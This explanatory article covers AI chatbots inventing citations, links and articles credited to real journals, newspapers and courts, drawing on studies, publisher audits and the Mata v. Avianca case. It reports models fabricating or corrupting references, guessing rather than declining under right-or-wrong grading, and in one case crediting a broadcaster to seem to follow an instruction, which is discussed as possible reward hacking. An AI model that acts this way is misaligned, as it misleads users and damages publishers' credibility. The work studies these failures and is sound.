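# Citations and Sources That AI Systems Invent and Credit to Real Publishers

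## How a language model comes to invent a source

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are programs trained to continue text by predicting likely next words. When a user asks for sources, a model sometimes supplies a reference to an article, court opinion, paper, book or web page that nobody wrote, and credits it to a real newspaper, court, journal or archive. Such references have appeared in scientific papers, government reports and court filings, as in Mata v. Avianca in 2023. Researchers call them a kind of hallucination, the common term for false content that a model presents as fact.

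Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, reports a fabricated citation from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. He asked it for recent papers on RFM analysis, which ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. GPT-4.1 listed "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora, in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice* for 2010, volume 12, issue 1, pages 1 to 10. The paper does not exist, but the journal does. Two marketing researchers named Chitturi and Raghunathan have published together, though their initials differ from the ones GPT-4.1 gave. A real 2005 article by Fader, Hardie and Lee also has a title that begins "RFM and CLV".

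If GPT-4.1 had returned the 2005 article with a wrong year or a missing author, the result would have been a corrupted citation, which refers to a real work but gets details wrong. Niimi's records include an example, in which GPT-4.1 gave the correct title, year and first author for a 2022 paper on a model called Mega but listed co-authors who had no part in it. An unsupported citation is harder to spot. If the model had cited the 2005 article with every detail right but in support of a claim the article does not make, only someone who read the article would notice the error, because a catalogue search would not reveal it.

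Researchers draw the line between fabricated and corrupted citations in different places. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) counts a citation as real if it gives the wrong year or journal for a real work. Naboulsi counts a citation that combines a real title with another real work's authors as fabricated, reasoning that the combination identifies a work that does not exist.

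### Writing a reference one part at a time

A language model writes a reference the way it writes any other text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. For a reference in the usual order, the probability of the whole line is a product:

P(reference) = P(authors | request) × P(title | request, authors) × P(journal | request, authors, title) × P(year and pages | everything before)

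In the RFM case, the request makes the surnames of marketing researchers likely. Those names and the topic make a title beginning "RFM and CLV" likely, and the title makes a journal of direct marketing likely. Pages 1 to 10 are ordinary numbers for the first article in an issue. If the answer includes a link, the model generates it the same way, starting with a familiar domain and adding a plausible path. Each part can be likely given what comes before it even though the whole reference matches no real publication, because no step looks up the finished reference in a catalogue. Niimi infers from the output that GPT-4.1 merged several real entries, but he did not look inside the model.

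Librarians see the same pattern. *I can't find the citations that ChatGPT gave me*, a help page from the University of Missouri–Kansas City library, describes references that combine a real author and a real journal with an invented title, date and page range.

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, measured how often models get each part of a reference wrong. They had nine open models generate 108,000 references on computer-science topics from memory, then checked each field against OpenAlex, a bibliographic database, and searched the web when a case was unclear. Every model got author names wrong more often than titles, years or venues. When asked for fifteen references at a time, the strongest model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, got the title right in 40.2% of them, the year in 40.6%, the venue in 38.6%, the authors in 13.1% and everything in 8.0%. If errors in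 the fields were independent, it would have got everything right in less than 1%. So the model seems to reproduce some references nearly whole and assemble others from separate parts.

Chen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect errors from the model's internal activations. A classifier trained to spot wrong authors did little better than chance on wrong titles or years, which suggests that the model represents errors in different fields separately. Accuracy dropped after the first two references in a list, but citation style made no difference.

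### Why well-known works come out better

Whether a model reproduces a reference correctly depends heavily on how often its training text mentions the work. Outsiders cannot count those mentions in commercial training data, so researchers use citation counts as a stand-in.

Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of twenty computer-science topics and looked up all 100 on Google Scholar. Nineteen were wholly fabricated. For the other 81, he compared the generated record with the true one and found a correlation of 0.75 between textual similarity and the logarithm of the citation count. An increase from 10 citations to 100 therefore goes with about the same gain in similarity as an increase from 100 to 1,000. The model reproduced the records of papers with more than roughly 1,000 citations almost word for word. The sample is small, and the correlation leaves out the fabricated papers, which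 have no true record to compare with, so it bears more directly on corrupted citations than on fabricated ones. The model also picked the papers, and *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that model-made references lean towards highly cited papers even more than human ones do.

Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, avoided that problem by choosing the papers themselves. They drew a random sample of 9,108 papers from a pool of 1.92 million, across eight disciplines and balanced by citation count. They then gave three models each paper's title and year and asked who wrote it. The error rate, which counts both invented and omitted names, exceeded 98% for papers with at most two citations. For the most cited papers, it fell to about 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

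Each doubling of a paper's citation count cut the odds of error by about a third (34 to 36%). At that rate, ten doublings, from 2 citations to 2,048, would reduce a 98% error rate (odds of 49 to 1) to about 40% (0.66 to 1). Few papers are cited that often. The median paper in the pool had seven citations, and 37% had two or fewer, so the typical paper falls in the range where the models do worst. The absolute error rates partly reflect padding, because the prompt demanded a list of names and gave the models no way to decline. For papers with a single author, the models gave 2.5 names on average, 2.3 of them false.

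A model that scores low here may still hold some trace of the paper. When Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4o four complete author lists and asked it to pick the right one, it scored 79% after correction for chance, even on papers with at most two citations. The score stayed well above chance but fell when a wrong list had a real collaborator of the first author swapped in, so some of this recognition probably rests on loose association between names and topics.

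They also examined the internal state of two open models just before the first word of the answer, and could predict a paper's citation count from it fairly well (R² of about 0.6, against 0.13 from the title alone). The models therefore contain a signal that a paper is obscure before they begin to write, so it is puzzling that models so often produce a reference instead of declining.

### The argument of Kalai and colleagues

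*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, gives the most developed explanation. Its argument has one part for each of the two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns the distribution of a huge body of text and becomes a base model. Post-training then shapes the base model into an assistant.

For pretraining, they compare generating text with a simpler task, labelling a given statement valid or invalid. Half the test statements come from the training text, which they assume to be entirely true. The other half are random picks from the set of plausible falsehoods. Write |V| for the number of valid statements and |E| for the number of plausible falsehoods. Any base model can do the labelling if one accepts exactly those statements to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|. They prove that

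generation error rate ≥ 2 × labelling error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the accepted statements and their share of the training distribution.

The labelling can fail in two ways. If it accepts a falsehood, the model has given that statement a probability above the threshold and will sometimes generate it. If it rejects a truth, some of the training distribution lies below the threshold, and a calibrated model must put a matching share of its own probability there. Valid statements below the threshold can account for at most |V|/|E| of that share, so the rest goes to falsehoods. For references, |V|/|E| is tiny because the wrong combinations of authors, volume and pages for any real paper vastly outnumber the right one. Standard pretraining also pushes δ towards zero.

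Labelling errors are unavoidable where facts follow no pattern. The paper's example is birthdays, which can't be worked out from people's names. The paper shows that for such facts the error rate is at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once, minus small corrections. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With a billion training examples, the corrections, apart from δ, come to roughly one percentage point. Volume and page numbers are arbitrary in the same way, while author names are less so, since surnames cluster by field. A paper that the training text mentions once is like a person whose birthday appears only in an obituary, which fits the citation-count results.

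The bound follows from fitting the distribution of text, whether or not the model predicts word by word. It applies only to calibrated base models. A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, so Kalai and colleagues reject the view that hallucination is inevitable.

Kalai and colleagues argue that finished assistants still invent sources because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of naming the correct source, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and declining earns 0. If a wrong answer loses one point, the same guess averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so declining scores higher. The two choices break even at a penalty of one-ninth of a point. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each test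 and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds t.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score, 10% chance of being right | Average score, 80% chance of being right | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 (t = 0.5) | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 (t = 0.75) | −2.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
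| 9 (t = 0.9) | −8.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. Nine of the ten popular tests it reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher, but if each wrong answer lost a point, it would score −51 per hundred questions, against −4 for the newer model.

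### Objections and tests

In the blog post *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, Abbott objects that OpenAI's passage on scoreboards confuses generating fluent language with generating valid statements. The objection has some force against the claim that scoring causes hallucination, because a base model that nobody has tuned to any test also makes errors, as the first half of Kalai and colleagues' argument proves. It has less force against the narrower claim that scoring makes the errors persist.

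The theory is also limited in how it defines truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala, on which the 2025 paper builds, defines a fact as whatever the distribution of documents contains. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. A correct reference to a paper that Wikipedia never mentions would count as an error. The 2025 version is more flexible because it lets the analyst choose which statements count as errors.

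Naboulsi tested the incentive account on citations. He put 900 questions in law, medicine and other academic fields to twelve open-model versions from successive training stages, and changed only the prompt. In post-trained models, asking for citations raised the share of answers with a fabricated or unsupported citation from 34% to 74%. In base models the share fell from 9% to under 1%, but these models seldom cite anything, so the drop is little evidence that they are careful. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources did not have the same effect. Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on questions about obscure real works, where the incentive to bluff should be strongest, but that pattern did not appear. Simple instruction-following could explain the rise just as well as a learned tendency to appear well sourced. His own verdict is "possibly,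 but not proven", and settling the question would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

Other evidence supports the incentive account but does not settle it. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning that rewards only correct outcomes makes models less likely to decline to answer. It cites a benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues in which tuning models for reasoning worsened their ability to abstain by 24% on average.

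The proposed remedy has drawbacks. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) makes the theoretical point that permission to abstain turns a hard limit into a trade-off with the number of questions answered. In practice, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer more than half. Penalties can also have unintended effects. *KARL* (2026), which presents a training method for abstention, reports that when a language model alone sorted answers into right, wrong and abstaining, the model in training drifted towards ambiguous replies. The grader could accept these as correct if they contained the answer and as abstentions if they did not.

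### What web search changes

Retrieval means searching the web or a database and giving the results to the model before or while it answers. The model can then copy a reference from a page instead of composing one from memory. *I can't find the citations that ChatGPT gave me*, a help page from the Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute library, describes invented citations as less of a problem now that the major models can search. Models still invent citations, partly because a model that has a search tool can answer without using it.

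In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models that could search the web. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. The operator's instructions explain part of such gaps, but most of the difference came from the models themselves. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478. Even after a search, answers mixed retrieved material with what the model had learned in training, and some claims came from search results that the answer did not cite.

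Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models with search the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for full bibliographic entries. The models got 92.7% of fields right for popular papers, 82.0% for little-cited ones and 65.0% for recent ones, so search did not fully make up for missing memory. GPT-5 skipped the search for 12.2% of the popular papers. All three models searched for the recent papers almost every time and still did badly, so the weak point there is finding the right record or copying it. The companies' interfaces do not show whether a model copied a given field from a page or filled it in from memory.

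Most errors in this test were small. Of 1,372 faulty entries, 65% had only one or two wrong or missing fields, and 1% clearly described a different paper. Search seems to shift the problem from fabricated citations towards corrupted ones, although every request in this test named a real paper, which gave little opportunity to invent a whole one.

A model can give dead or invented links even when it has searched the web. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) sorted dead links by whether the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, held a copy of the page. They counted links with no copy as invented, and these made up 3 to 13% of links, depending on the system. A real page that the archive never saved would therefore be counted as invented. Every dead link from four OpenAI models was classed as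 invented, while most of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent, which browses in many steps before it writes a report, led to pages that had once been live. Rao and colleagues suggest that some systems blend address patterns from the pages they retrieve into new addresses that look right, but they could not check this without access to the systems' internals.

A chatbot that searches the web sometimes cannot open the page it needs. RPI Library warns that the chatbot's search engine may be out of date, that some sites block it, and that it may summarise a page wrongly. Academic publishers are among the sites that block automated visitors. Rao and colleagues checked links in two datasets, and in one of them, sites blocked their link checker on 7 to 17% of links, depending on the model. Most of those links belonged to publishers such as ScienceDirect and Oxford University Press. A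 model that cannot open an article has only a title, perhaps a snippet, and its memory to work from. Kalai and colleagues point out that under right-or-wrong grading, a guess still scores better than an admission that the search failed.

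## Articles and links credited to news publishers that never ran them

In spring 2023, a researcher asked the British newspaper The Guardian about an article that one of its reporters had apparently written a few years earlier. The reporter found the article plausible, but nobody at the paper could find it, even in the records of deletions. The paper concluded that an AI system had made the article up, according to MediaPost's *Fake 'Guardian' Article Attributed To ChatGPT, Publication Forms AI Working Group*.

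Chris Moran, the Guardian's head of editorial innovation, published an account of the case. InsideHook's *ChatGPT Has Been Making Up Fake Articles by "The Guardian"* quotes his explanation that when the researcher asked ChatGPT for articles on the subject, it "had simply made some up". He adds that the invented piece "even seemed believable to the person who absolutely hadn't written it". A model builds a reference from likely parts, so an invented headline will tend to sound familiar to the reporter it is credited to. A reporter's feeling that they could have written an article is therefore weak evidence that it exists.

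In remarks quoted by the technology news site Futurism, Moran worried that readers would start to ask "whether citations can be trusted in any way", because an invented article relies on the reputation of a real newspaper. He also worried that such inventions could feed "conspiracy theories about the mysterious removal of articles on sensitive issues". A reader who searches for an article and finds nothing cannot tell whether it never existed or an editor deleted it. Only the publisher's records can settle the matter, and a reader who suspects a cover-up has little reason to believe the publisher.

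Futurism reports that ChatGPT told a journalist that the AI researcher Kate Crawford was a leading critic of the podcaster Lex Fridman, and supplied links and citations that Crawford said were entirely fabricated. Two years later, the blog Tax Research UK (2025) reported that ChatGPT was inventing references to the blog's own posts. It advised readers to ask ChatGPT for only sources that exist, though the instruction alone gives the model no way to check.

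### Invented links to real investigations

By mid-2024 OpenAI had signed licensing deals with several news companies, and most of the announcements promised that ChatGPT would summarise the companies' reporting with credit and links. The union at one partner, Business Insider, wrote to management that OpenAI "may be downplaying rather than elevating our works", as Deck reported in *Business Insider's owner signed a huge OpenAI deal* (2024). Deck confirmed that ChatGPT was giving made-up web addresses for some of the site's biggest investigations.

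Two weeks later, *ChatGPT is hallucinating fake links to its news partners' biggest investigations* (Deck, 2024) reported the same fault in ChatGPT's links to ten more partners: the Associated Press, The Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times, The Times, Le Monde, El País, The Atlantic, The Verge, Vox and Politico. Deck used the free version of ChatGPT, mostly with the GPT-4o model. He typically asked it to search the web for a famous investigation and then link to the original. For the Financial Times's investigation of fraud at the payments company Wirecard, ChatGPT named the right newspaper but linked to two other sites that had retold the story. When Deck asked for the original article, ChatGPT gave an address on the newspaper's site that led to an error page.

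ChatGPT guessed an address close to the real one for an Atlantic article about Books3, a database of copyrighted books used to train language models. It got the section, year and month right, but gave the keywords "books3 dataset ai copyright infringement" and the number 675324 instead of "books3 database generative ai training copyright infringement" and 675363. The citation was corrupted rather than fabricated, since the article exists, but a reader who clicks the link sees much the same result as in the Guardian case.

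In March 2024 OpenAI began putting the name of a cited site in brackets, with a link to the story. Nieman Lab, which published Deck's article, reports that these links worked far more often than links elsewhere in the answer. OpenAI declined to explain the difference. One possible reason is that the software copies bracketed links from search results, while the model generates the others word by word. Links were most likely to fail when Deck asked for the first outlet to report a story, or for a link to an article that ChatGPT had already summarised.

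Deck did not calculate a failure rate or present his tests as a full audit. ChatGPT also gave some correct links, including one to Politico's 2022 publication of the leaked Supreme Court decision on abortion. OpenAI told him that the citation features promised in its contracts were still in development. That explained why the partners' links were no better than anyone else's, but not why ChatGPT made up an address when it did not have one.

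### The Tow Center's test of eight AI search tools

In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, which measured how well eight AI search tools could identify news articles from excerpts. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, ran the test. It had run a similar one on ChatGPT alone, which the Review published in November 2024. For the larger test, the researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers and copied an excerpt from each. They gave every excerpt to all eight tools, 1,600 queries in all, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results.

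The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity, an AI search engine, did best with 37% wrong, and Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, did worst with 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, credited 115 of its 200 excerpts to the wrong source. The paid Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 got more answers right than their free counterparts, but also more wrong, because they declined less often. The paid versions would still have scored higher under the right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

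Grok 3 and Gemini produced most of the bad links. Of Grok 3's 200 responses, 154 cited a page that returned an error, and so did more than half of Gemini's. The other tools did this far less often, though Grok 2 tended to link to a publisher's homepage instead of the article. The Tow Center counted broken and invented addresses together. The distinction matters less here than in Rao and colleagues' audit of research agents, where some dead links had once worked. Every excerpt in the Tow test came from an article Google could still find, so the right address would have opened.

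Licensing deals brought no consistent benefit and did not guarantee a correct link. Time magazine had agreements with both OpenAI and Perplexity, and the tools identified its articles more accurately than most other publishers' articles, though none of its partners' tools identified them all. The San Francisco Chronicle, owned by OpenAI partner Hearst, allowed OpenAI's search crawler to visit its site, but ChatGPT identified only one of its ten excerpts and gave no address for the article. Perplexity Pro cited copies on other sites for three of ten excerpts from the Texas Tribune, a Perplexity partner. These comparisons are rough because the test used only ten excerpts per publisher.

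The researchers ran each query once, but chatbots often answer the same question differently when asked again. Few readers also paste an excerpt into a chatbot to find its source. The test is therefore better evidence of what the tools did when they failed to find an article than of how often they get ordinary news questions wrong.

### Sourcing errors in the EBU and BBC study

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) examined how AI assistants answer ordinary news questions. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published the study, and the BBC led the research. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked in 14 languages and began each question with an instruction to use their own broadcaster's sources where possible. They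 then rated 2,709 responses for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorial slant and the separation of opinion from fact.

Forty-five percent of responses had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was a significant problem in 31% of responses, accuracy in 20% and context in 14%. These shares overlap because one response can have several problems. Subtracting 31% from 45% leaves 14% of responses that had a significant problem but no significant sourcing problem.

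| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem | Significant problems, but none in sourcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 4% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 22% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 12% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 14% |

Gemini's poor result was therefore almost entirely a matter of sourcing. Without Gemini, the sourcing figure for the other three comes to about 18%.

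The sourcing category covers much more than invented sources, including answers with no source and citations that do not support the claim. Perplexity, for example, told the German broadcaster ARD that its news programme Tagesschau had described Viktor Orbán's rule as "authoritarian and illiberal", but the cited page contained no such description. Completely invented links were a smaller group, and the EBU describes them as individual cases without giving a rate. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all produced them, and some pointed to the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK observed that on polarising topics such a link might suggest that it had removed an article without telling readers why, which was Moran's second worry two years earlier.

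Gemini more often named a broadcaster without listing it as a source. In 54% of its responses, it made sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to check. For example, it wrote "according to CBC News" above a list of five sources that did not include the Canadian broadcaster. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of responses. The EBU thinks the instruction to use a particular broadcaster may be responsible, because Gemini could appear to follow it by adding the broadcaster's name.

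Assistants also wrongly claimed that publishers had not covered a story. Perplexity told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that RTP had no coverage of why people hate Tesla, although it had. When Perplexity found nothing about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute on the site of Georgia's public broadcaster, it concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made one. The German broadcaster ZDF considered it damaging to its reputation when assistants falsely claimed it had not covered a story.

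The BBC had run a smaller study earlier in 2025. In the BBC's own results, the share of responses with a significant problem fell from 51% in that study to 37% in the later one. But the assistants had also become more willing to answer whether or not they had a good source. They refused 3% of questions in the first round and 0.5% (17 of 3,113) in the second.

### Results from late 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, the EBU was still quoting its 2025 results at a United Nations side event in Geneva, which Advanced Television covered in *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's annual survey used chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier. Other researchers have produced more recent evidence on how chatbots credit the news, but their tests differ too much from the EBU's for the results to show a single trend.

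Every morning in September 2025, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots in French for the five most important news events in Québec, with the exact address of at least one article for each. He reports in J-Source's *I used AI chatbots as a source of news for a month* that only 37% of the 839 responses had a complete and genuine address. Most of the rest led to an error page, a homepage or a section of a site. Roy asked for that day's news, so there was little time for articles to have been taken down.

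Gemini even credited one story to an outlet that does not exist, with a web address that means "fictitious example" in French. According to the story, school bus drivers had gone on strike, but the operators had actually withdrawn electric buses because of a technical fault. The address looks like a placeholder from sample code. Few readers would have taken it for a real newspaper's, but they would find it harder to catch an invented article credited to a real newspaper.

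By February 2026 the best chatbots answered questions about recent news accurately. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions written from same-day BBC reporting in six languages. Four scored above 90%, led by Gemini 3 Flash at 95.6%. GPT-5 scored 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. In a one-day comparison, scores fell by 16 to 17 points when the chatbots had to answer in their own words.

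The share of responses with at least one link ranged from 84.7% for Gemini 3 Pro to 98.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. Suzgun and colleagues found no significant correlation between how often the six chatbots gave links and how accurate they were, though six is a small sample for detecting one. GPT-5 ranked second for links and fifth for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro ranked last for links and third for accuracy.

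They also altered facts in some questions, as a reader who misremembers a story might. Accuracy dropped to between 19% and 70%, and the most susceptible model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. A test that uses only accurate questions is therefore a poor guide to how a model responds when a user asks about an event that never happened or an article that never existed.

In Canada, missing credit was more common than false credit. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about 140 Canadian news articles from February 2026, with web search on. Of the responses, 52% linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. Gemini named one in 2% of its responses and ChatGPT in 54%. When the researchers asked directly for sources, the rates rose to between 74% for Grok and 97% for Claude. Gemini rarely named outlets unless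 asked, which gives some support to the EBU's suspicion that the EBU's own instruction had caused the false credits, although the two studies tested different versions of Gemini. Claude, one of the systems tested, also did much of the audit's coding and analysis under the researchers' supervision.

Bridgman and Owen also tested the models without web search, on 2,267 news stories. For events after their training data ended, ChatGPT and Grok often made up a plausible account, for example that the Bank of Canada had held interest rates, when it had actually cut them. Claude usually replied that it lacked the information. For earlier events, 92% of the responses that showed some knowledge gave no source.

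Two other studies from 2026 suggest that sourcing is still uneven. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a test that put the same 22 questions to several chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but the chatbots were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* covers Forum AI's test of four chatbots, in which 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and about 36% contained a factual error. The 90% figure combines three kinds of failure, so it is not comparable with the EBU's 31% for sourcing.

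### Pages that a model cannot open

A publisher can ask AI companies to stay away by naming their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, in a file called robots.txt. The file has no legal force and works only if the crawler obeys it. A search tool that obeys may still find copies of a blocked article on other sites, and reports by other outlets that retell it. The model can then write a fluent summary from these sources and its training data, and may credit the original article without having retrieved it.

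Deck's tests in 2024 show that ChatGPT can invent article addresses even for publishers with licensing deals. For investigations by outlets such as The Verge, a technology news site, ChatGPT often linked first to sites that had retold the story. Its links were most likely to fail when Deck then asked for the original, and it gave invented addresses for The Verge too. The model could therefore describe what an article had reported and name its publisher without having the article's address. A block on the publisher's site makes this more likely.

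The Tow Center also found that ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article instead of the original. USA Today had blocked ChatGPT's crawler. The article was real, but Yahoo got the credit and the visit.

Some tools identified excerpts from articles they should not have been able to access. Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that had blocked it. The free version of Perplexity identified all ten excerpts from National Geographic, which had put its articles behind a paywall and blocked Perplexity's crawler. Perplexity may have ignored the block or found the text elsewhere. Columbia Journalism Review could not tell which, because both would produce the same correct answer.

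Blocking AI crawlers may greatly reduce how often assistants cite a publisher, as the BBC's case suggests. The BBC enforces its restrictions on crawlers and has threatened Perplexity with legal action. For its first study of AI assistants, it gave all four access to its site, as Laura Hazard Owen (2025) reported for Nieman Lab. In February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues tested models on questions drawn from BBC articles. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its responses, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini never. They think that compliance with the BBC's restrictions explains much of this gap. Claude and GPT-5 still answered at least 85% of the questions correctly, so other pages usually had the same facts.

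One BBC Hindi article put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant seafarers, while English-language maritime sites gave 10 to 12%. Models that found the English pages answered from them, and this kind of error can be hard to notice. Nearly a third of all errors in the test were of this type, in which the model found a page on the right topic with different details. If a user asks for the BBC's reporting and the model credits such an answer to the BBC, the citation is unsupported, even though every figure in the answer comes from a real page.

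Publishers' blocks on AI crawlers cannot explain all the failures in the Tow test. No publisher in the test blocked Copilot, yet Copilot declined to answer more questions than any other tool. Ten of the 20 publishers allowed Google's crawler for Gemini, but Gemini gave only one completely correct answer.

### How publishers have responded

A publisher asked about a missing article has to show that the article never existed. The Guardian could do so because it had a reporter to ask and records of what it had deleted. A newspaper without such records can say only that it has not found the article, which may once have existed. The Guardian also set up a working group on AI.

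Redirects can hide the fact that a link is false by sending readers to a real article instead of an error page. The Atlantic's site sent readers who followed ChatGPT's false Books3 link to another technology story from the same month. In another of Deck's tests, ChatGPT wrongly dated the magazine's 2019 investigation of the film director Bryan Singer to October 2014 and made up a link, which led to an article from that month about the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram. Software that tests links by looking for error pages would count both as working. Readers would learn more from an error page with a notice that the address had never belonged to an article, provided the publisher's records could support the claim.

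Such measures reach only readers who follow the link. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The others see a headline and a newspaper's name and may never find out that the article does not exist.

Publishers with licensing deals have mostly taken their complaints to OpenAI. In 2024 a spokesperson for The Atlantic told Deck that the magazine was reporting inaccuracies to the company, and the Financial Times said that good attribution should come before a quick release. The Atlantic's union demanded more details of the contract. A deal usually gives the AI company direct access to articles, so it does not need to crawl the site and should receive correct web addresses along with the text. According to Press Gazette, The Guardian has for years run a paid software interface,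 or API, which gave this kind of access before most AI deals. Still, Mark Howard, Time's chief operating officer, told the Tow Center that its AI partners intended to present its articles correctly but had not committed to being right every time.

Public broadcasters have turned to common standards and to regulators. With its 2025 study, the EBU published a toolkit for AI developers, which EBU staff and the BBC based on the errors they had found. The broadcasters want credit in an agreed format, prominent links to the original article, and control over whether assistants may use their work. In the study's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (EBU, 2025), they also call on European and national regulators to enforce existing laws on digital services and media pluralism, and say they are looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling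 basis. Some Canadian publishers have instead sued OpenAI over copyright.

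## Mata v. Avianca and its invented court opinions

On 1 March 2023, a New York law firm filed a brief in the federal case Mata v. Avianca that relied on court opinions ChatGPT had invented. That June the judge, P. Kevin Castel, imposed sanctions (court penalties) on the firm and two of its lawyers. Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) gives a full account. Anyone can check whether a cited US court opinion exists, because the citation gives its place in print, whereas the Guardian needed its own records to show that an article had never existed.

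### How a case citation works

US courts follow earlier decisions, so lawyers support their arguments by citing the opinions in which judges explained those decisions. Publishers collect the opinions in series of books called reporters. Dingledy (2024) gives the example of Brown v. Board of Education, 347 U.S. 483 (1954), in *How to Find a Case with the Citation*. Brown and the Board of Education are the parties. The Supreme Court decided the case in 1954, and the opinion begins on page 483 of volume 347 of United States Reports, the Court's official reporter.

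Many reporters cover several courts, and a citation to one of those also names the court. The main case in the Mata brief looked like this:

Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)

"F.3d" stands for the third series of the Federal Reporter, which has published federal appeals court opinions since 1993, according to Georgetown Law Library's *Case Law Research Guide*. "11th Cir." is the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Trial-court opinions appear in the Federal Supplement ("F. Supp."), and some opinions have only a number in Westlaw, a subscription database.

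A citation's volume, reporter and page identify one place in print, so a reader can check it without knowing anything about the case. Dingledy lists two free websites, Google Scholar and Court Listener, that accept a citation such as "347 U.S. 483". If a different case comes up, part of the citation is wrong, and the reader can search for the parties' names in case the lawyer mistyped a number. If neither search finds a case cited to the Federal Reporter, the case almost certainly does not exist.

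### From the injury claim to the admission

Roberto Mata claimed that a metal serving cart struck his left knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York on 27 August 2019. He sued in a state court in July 2020, but Avianca had filed for bankruptcy two months earlier, which automatically halted lawsuits against it. The two sides dropped that suit, and Mata sued again in February 2022, after Avianca had emerged from bankruptcy. Avianca moved the case to federal court and asked Castel to dismiss it because Mata had filed too late. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, allows two years for such claims, and Mata had missed the deadline by about five months. His lawyers wanted a precedent showing that the bankruptcy had paused the two-year period.

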